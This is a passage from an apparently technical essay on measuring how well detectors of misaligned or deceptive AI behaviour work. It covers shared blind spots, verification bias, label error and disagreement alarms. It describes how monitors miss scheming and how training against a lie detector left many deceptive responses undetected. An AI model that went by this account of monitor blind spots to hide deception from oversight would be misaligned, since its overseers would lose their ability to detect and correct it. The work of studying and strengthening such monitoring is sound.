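| Estimated number of misaligned transcripts (true value 100) | 100 | 225 |
| Estimated sensitivity of the behavioural test (true value 90%) | 90% | 41% |

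The latent class model treats about 125 benign transcripts as misaligned. The behavioural test correctly labels nearly all of them benign, but these results are counted as misses, so the test's estimated sensitivity falls by more than half.

A second population would not prevent this. Suppose the developer applied the Hui–Walter model to the probe and the monitor, using model organisms with a prevalence of 50% as the second population. If the false alarms had the same correlation in both populations, the estimate for deployment would still be about 225 misaligned transcripts.

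The assumption of equal accuracy also becomes harder to rely on when cases are rare. Suppose one detector's false-positive rate is 1% on the organisms but 1.2% in deployment. The difference adds about 200 false alarms, twice the number of real cases. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with the sensitivity and specificity from the organisms, would then estimate the prevalence at 0.32% instead of 0.1%.

Shared misses would push the estimated prevalence down instead of up, so it is not a safe bound in either direction.

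### What agreement can still reveal

Even with a common blind spot, the model can compare detectors. Let h be the share of misaligned cases that look benign to all of them. Each detector flags those cases at its false-positive rate, so its true informativeness is

J = (1 − h) × J among visible cases.

The factor 1 − h is the same for every detector, so it cancels from the ratio of any two detectors' J values. In the shared-miss example, the model estimates J as 0.85 when the true value is 0.51, but it would still rank the detectors correctly. A developer could therefore use it to choose between two versions of a probe, as long as both miss the same hidden cases and no pair of detectors shares other errors. The comparison fails if one version detects some of the cases that the other detectors miss, which is the improvement a developer would most want to find.

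False-positive rates are easier to learn, because a detector's false-positive rate cannot exceed its positive rate unless J is negative. This bound requires no latent class model or assumption about dependence. In the rarity example, each detector flags 1.09% of the traffic, so its false-positive rate is at most 1.09%, close to the true 1%. The alert counts that IT Brief UK reports likewise imply that fewer than one in 10,000 benign trajectories triggered a moderate alert. The bound applies only to the traffic on which the developer measured it, and it does not limit the rate of missed cases. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, which could mean either that no scheming occurred or that the monitor missed it.

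If a detector's accuracy stays the same, its positive rate changes only when the prevalence does. A sudden rise after a new model's release is therefore worth investigating, even if the prevalence is unknown. The rise could reflect a change in how people use the model, but reviewers can check the flagged transcripts.

A fall is harder to interpret, because training can change what detectors miss. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used a lie detector to decide which responses would get a more reliable review during training. They set its threshold to catch 99% of deceptive responses. After training, 14% of responses from their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, were deceptive and undetected, as were 34% of responses from a model with 1 billion parameters. If the detector had still caught 99% of deceptive responses, at most 1% of all responses could have been deceptive and undetected.

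In the shared-miss example, suppose that training raises the hidden share of misaligned cases from 40% to 60% while the true prevalence stays at 10%. Each detector's positive rate falls from 10.1% to 8.4%. The latent class model's estimate of prevalence would fall from 6% to 4%, and its estimate of each detector's sensitivity would stay at 90%, although the true sensitivity had fallen from 56% to 39%. A downward trend is therefore better evidence of progress when it comes from a detector that was not used in training.

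## Known labels and checks that do not assume independence

Investigators can discover a blind spot that all the detectors share by using a trustworthy label on a case they all miss, which they cannot do from the detectors' agreement alone. In partial verification, they establish the truth about only some of the cases, by other means such as a biopsy or a thorough investigation.

### Fitting verified and unverified cases together

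The latent class model needs only a small change to use both kinds of case. Write P(y | present) and P(y | absent) for the probability of a pattern of results y in people with and without the condition. Each case then contributes one of these terms to the likelihood:

- π P(y | present) if verification found the condition
- (1 − π) P(y | absent) if verification ruled it out
- the sum of the two if nobody verified the case

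The EM algorithm works as before, except that verified cases keep a probability of 1 or 0 in every round. A few labels are also enough to rule out the mirror solution, and they tie the hidden class to whatever the verification measures.

Labels can distinguish between explanations that fit the test results equally well. In the earlier four-test example, shared misses by tests 1 and 2 gave the same results as shared false alarms by tests 3 and 4. Of the 10,000 people, 218 are negative on tests 1 and 2 but positive on tests 3 and 4. About these people, the two explanations differ sharply: 70% have the condition if tests 1 and 2 share misses, but only 4% do if tests 3 and 4 share false alarms. Verifying ten of the 218 would nearly always show which explanation is correct.

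Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that different models of the dependence between tests are hard to tell apart. Their 2008 paper, *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy from Studies with Multiple Raters and Partial Gold Standard Evaluation*, extended two families of these models to include verified cases. According to a National Institutes of Health summary, verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence structure. Adding more tests is a poor substitute for verifying cases. *Latent Class Analysis*, the paper on tests for schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to distinguish with ten tests or fewer, and few studies could use more.

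Albert and Dodd considered both verifying people purely at random and choosing whom to verify based on their test results. In the four-test example, a random sample would need about 460 people to include ten of the 218 informative people. Verifying a hundred people who were positive on all four tests would barely help to distinguish the two explanations, because both imply that more than 99% of such people have the condition.

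Labeling a small percentage of cases does not correct every model, though. Suppose investigators verify a random 1,000 of the 10,000 people in the three-test example of shared misses, then fit a model to all 10,000 that still assumes independence. The estimated sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 falls only from 91.4% to 88.1%, still above the true 80%, because the 9,000 unverified people outweigh the verified ones. The verified people alone, about 200 of whom have the condition, would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. They would also show that the tests are not independent, since tests 1 and 2 would miss the same 24 or so of the 200, instead of the eight expected under independence. Investigators should therefore compare the combined estimate with the one from verified cases alone, and revise the model if the two disagree.

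### How many labels a detector needs

If enough known positives are available, measuring sensitivity requires no latent class model. A developer who wants a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points needs

n = Se (1 − Se) × (1.96 / 0.10)²

known positives. The worst case is a sensitivity of 50%, which requires 96. A sensitivity of 90% requires about 35, although the formula is only approximate when so few misses are expected. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the worst case to 384. If a detector catches all 96 known positives, its sensitivity is probably above 97%, but only for cases like the ones in the sample. Model organisms can supply 96 positives cheaply, but a detector may be less sensitive to misalignment in deployment.

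Finding positives in deployment traffic takes many labels if misalignment is rare. When transcripts are chosen for verification at random, finding 96 positives takes about 960 labels at a prevalence of 10%, 9,600 at 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts contains one misaligned transcript on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

Labels on randomly chosen transcripts are still useful for checking the estimated prevalence. If reviewers find no misalignment in 1,000 random transcripts, the prevalence is probably below 0.3%, whether or not the detectors' errors are correlated. In the shared-miss example, the latent class model estimates a prevalence of 6%, which implies 60 misaligned transcripts in 1,000. Reviewers who could recognize the hidden cases would find about 100. Those 100 would also show that each detector's sensitivity was near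 56%, not 90%.

### Verifying only flagged cases

Developers can find positives with less work by reviewing only the transcripts that the detectors flag. In the earlier example of rare misalignment, 100 of 100,000 transcripts are misaligned, and the probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 1,089 transcripts, and reviewing them all would find 90 misaligned ones. The developer would then know the exact share of flags that are correct (8.3%), but would know nothing about the ten misaligned transcripts that the probe missed. The probe's sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity zero if they were calculated from the reviewed transcripts alone.

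This is an extreme form of verification bias. Alonzo, in *Verification Bias*, describes the usual medical version, in which people who appear to be at high risk are more likely to receive a costly or invasive reference test. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, recommends in its course notes that investigators verify everyone who tests positive and a random sample of those who test negative. If f is the share of cases that the test flags, a the share of flagged cases with the condition, and b the share of unflagged cases with it, then

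Se = f a / [f a + (1 − f) b].

The correction assumes that the verified cases in each group are representative of that group. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* discusses this assumption, under which the decision to verify depends only on the test result. The assumption would fail if reviewers examined an unflagged transcript because a user had complained about it. Such transcripts are more likely to be misaligned than other unflagged ones, so the formula would overestimate the number of missed cases. Choosing the sample at random avoids this problem.

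Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 51 correction methods for studies that verify only some participants. Three deal with differential verification, in which some participants receive a different and possibly less accurate reference test. A developer would face this problem if people investigated every flagged transcript but a language model labelled the sample of unflagged ones.

None of these methods can make up for missing information when the condition is rare. In the example, ten misaligned transcripts remain among 98,911 unflagged ones. If reviewers check a random 1,000 of those, they have about a 90% chance of finding none of the ten, in which case they will estimate the probe's sensitivity at 100%. If they find one, it counts as about 99 missed cases, and the estimate drops to 48%. The method's estimate of the number of missed cases is correct on average, but no single study of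 this size would give a useful estimate.

Reviewers could do better by sampling more heavily from transcripts just below the threshold and weighting each case found there correspondingly less. Misaligned transcripts that look entirely benign would still appear only in the sparse sample of low-scoring transcripts.

### Spending labels on a panel of judges

A developer can also use labels to improve how a panel of judges combines its votes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on benchmarks: keeping every judge, and keeping only the three, five or ten that were most accurate on the labelled items. The judges were language models and reward models, which score answers for use in training, and their task was to pick the better of two answers.

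In the main experiment, Li labelled half of the items and repeated the comparison over 100 random splits. The labels served to weight each judge by its accuracy, and then to calibrate the combined score, so that answers with a stated probability of 80% would be correct 80% of the time. Li measured the results by log loss, which is lower when the method gives a higher probability to the correct answer:

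| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Judges | Loss, all judges | Loss, best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Keeping every judge gave the lower loss in all comparisons except one on LLMBar, where the ten best judges did about as well. Li then varied the number of labels from 20 upwards. The full panel did better at every number of labels, especially when there were few. On RewardBench, it reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the best five judges needed more than 300.

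Li explains that even a weak judge can add information once labels show how it errs. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its votes.

But the reported losses are suspiciously low. Each item on which the method favors the wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss before averaging. Li reports a loss of 0.023 for a calibrated majority vote on JudgeBench, so the vote can have been wrong on at most 3.3% of items. Before calibration, it was wrong on 29.6%. Calibration can correct a general tendency to favor one answer, but it adds no information about individual items, so an improvement of this size is implausible. Perhaps the correct answer had the same code in nearly every item, and the calibration step learned to predict that code and largely ignore the judges. Until someone rules this out, the 75-label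 figure is a poor basis for planning a study.

The results from before calibration are more plausible, and they favor selecting the best judges over using all of them. On JudgeBench, the majority vote was right on 70.4% of items, a weighted vote of all the judges on 73.9%, and a weighted vote of the best three on 80.3%. On RewardBench, the figures were 90.2%, 93.6% and 95.7%. Labels therefore helped considerably in identifying the best judges. This was also necessary for Kohli's panels, and it may not be possible from votes alone.

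### Labels checked by a stronger model

Deception researchers often need more labels than people can provide. In the training data for *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a statement as a falsehood if it contradicted the context. They built about three quarters of the transcripts by adding follow-up questions to existing data. For example, they took a conversation whose answer was already designated truthful or deceptive, added the question "Did you answer accurately?", and supplied the reply "Yes" or "No". The correct label follows from how they built the transcript. They also used language-model judges to filter the data.

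To estimate how many labels were still wrong, they compared the labels with verdicts from Claude Fable 5, which received a general definition of this kind of falsehood. The estimated error rate was 0.74% (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%), or about 1,200 of the 163,016 transcripts.

A check like this can find mistakes that a careful reader would recognize, such as an answer that the original data set wrongly marks as deceptive, but not mistakes that the reader also makes. Suppose that 3% of the labels were wrong, that Fable 5 was wrong on 2.5% of transcripts, and that both were wrong on 2.38%. The labels and Fable 5 would again disagree on 0.74% of transcripts, 0.62% because of wrong labels and 0.12% because of errors by Fable 5. The interval allows for sampling error but not for shared mistakes. If the two were never wrong on the same transcript, the disagreement rate would overstate the share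 of wrong labels, because it would also include every error by Fable 5.

Shared mistakes are less likely when a label follows from how the researchers built the transcript than when it depends on a model's judgement. For politically sensitive questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues used labels from Claude Haiku 4.5 and kept only answers it scored above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for deception. This excluded the ambiguous answers, which may also be the hardest for a probe to classify.

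The check also covers only falsehoods visible in the transcript, so it cannot verify labels for denials of a hidden goal. The data are mostly artificial, so a low error rate is weak evidence of how accurate labels would be for real deployment traffic.

Even the same error rate would be a much bigger problem in deployment. In the FIBS data, half the transcripts contain a falsehood, so an error rate of 0.74% barely changes a detector's measured accuracy. Suppose a labeller with this error rate labels 100,000 deployment transcripts, of which 100 are misaligned. It correctly labels about 99 of the misaligned transcripts, but it also labels about 739 benign ones as misaligned. If the probe from the earlier example makes errors unrelated to the labeller's, it flags only about 97 of these 838 transcripts. Its sensitivity would appear to be 12%, although it is actually 90%. Labels accurate enough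 to train a detector may therefore be far too inaccurate to measure its sensitivity to something rare.

### Alarms from disagreement alone

Some checks need neither labels nor assumptions about how errors depend on one another. Suppose two judges each give a yes-or-no verdict on 100 items and disagree on 30. On each of those 30, exactly one judge is wrong, so together they make at least 30 errors. At least one judge therefore makes 15 or more errors and is at most 85% accurate. In general, if two judges disagree on a share D of the items, their average accuracy is at most 1 − D/2.

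*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* turns this kind of reasoning into a test of whether a group of classifiers can all meet a stated requirement. The paper's version uses only the number of items each classifier flags, and requires sensitivity and specificity to both be above 50%. It checks whether there is any possible number of true cases at which all the classifiers could meet the requirement. If there is none, at least one classifier must be failing the requirement.

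For example, suppose one detector flags 70 of 100 items and another flags 20. The first can have a specificity above 50% only if there are more than 40 true cases, since otherwise too many of its flags would be false positives. The second can have a sensitivity above 50% only if there are fewer than 40. No number satisfies both conditions, so the alarm sounds. With this requirement, the alarm sounds only if the numbers of items flagged differ by at least half the total, and a difference that large would probably arouse suspicion anyway.

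Comparing verdicts item by item is more powerful than comparing totals. If two detectors each flag 50 of 100 items but never the same ones, their totals are identical, yet their average accuracy is at most 50%. Corrada-Emmanuel makes the same point in the 2025 paper on alarms for language-model judges, which extends the method to more than two possible verdicts.

The paper's example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers, which GPT-4 and a group of researchers each graded as "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". They disagreed on nine pairs. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no set of correct grades would let both graders be more than 50% accurate on each of the three grades, so the alarm should sound. But the published counts allow such a set, with A better in 4 pairs, B better in 16 and 5 ties. GPT-4 would then be right on 75%, 62.5% and 100% of these, and the researchers on 100%, 100% and 60%.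 Both graders were in fact 50% accurate or less on at least one grade when measured against the majority verdicts of human experts, but this can't be deduced from their disagreements alone.

If calculated correctly, the alarm cannot be false, but it can easily fail to go off. Both papers acknowledge that errors shared by the judges do not trigger it, so two judges who agree on all 100 items could both be wrong on 40 of them. In the shared-miss example, any two of the detectors disagree on about 10% of transcripts, which proves only that their average accuracy is at most 95%. Each detector is right on 91% of all transcripts, so it would meet a 90% accuracy requirement while missing 44% of the misaligned transcripts.

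The alarm also doesn't show which judge is wrong, and the error may be in the answer key. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a doubtful answer key as one more judge. If the FIBS estimate is a simple rate of disagreement, this means that either the label or Fable 5 is wrong on at least 0.74% of transcripts, but it sets no upper limit. Setting one requires independent labels for transcripts on which the two agree. If people checked a random 300 of those and found no errors, the rate of shared errors would probably be below 1%.
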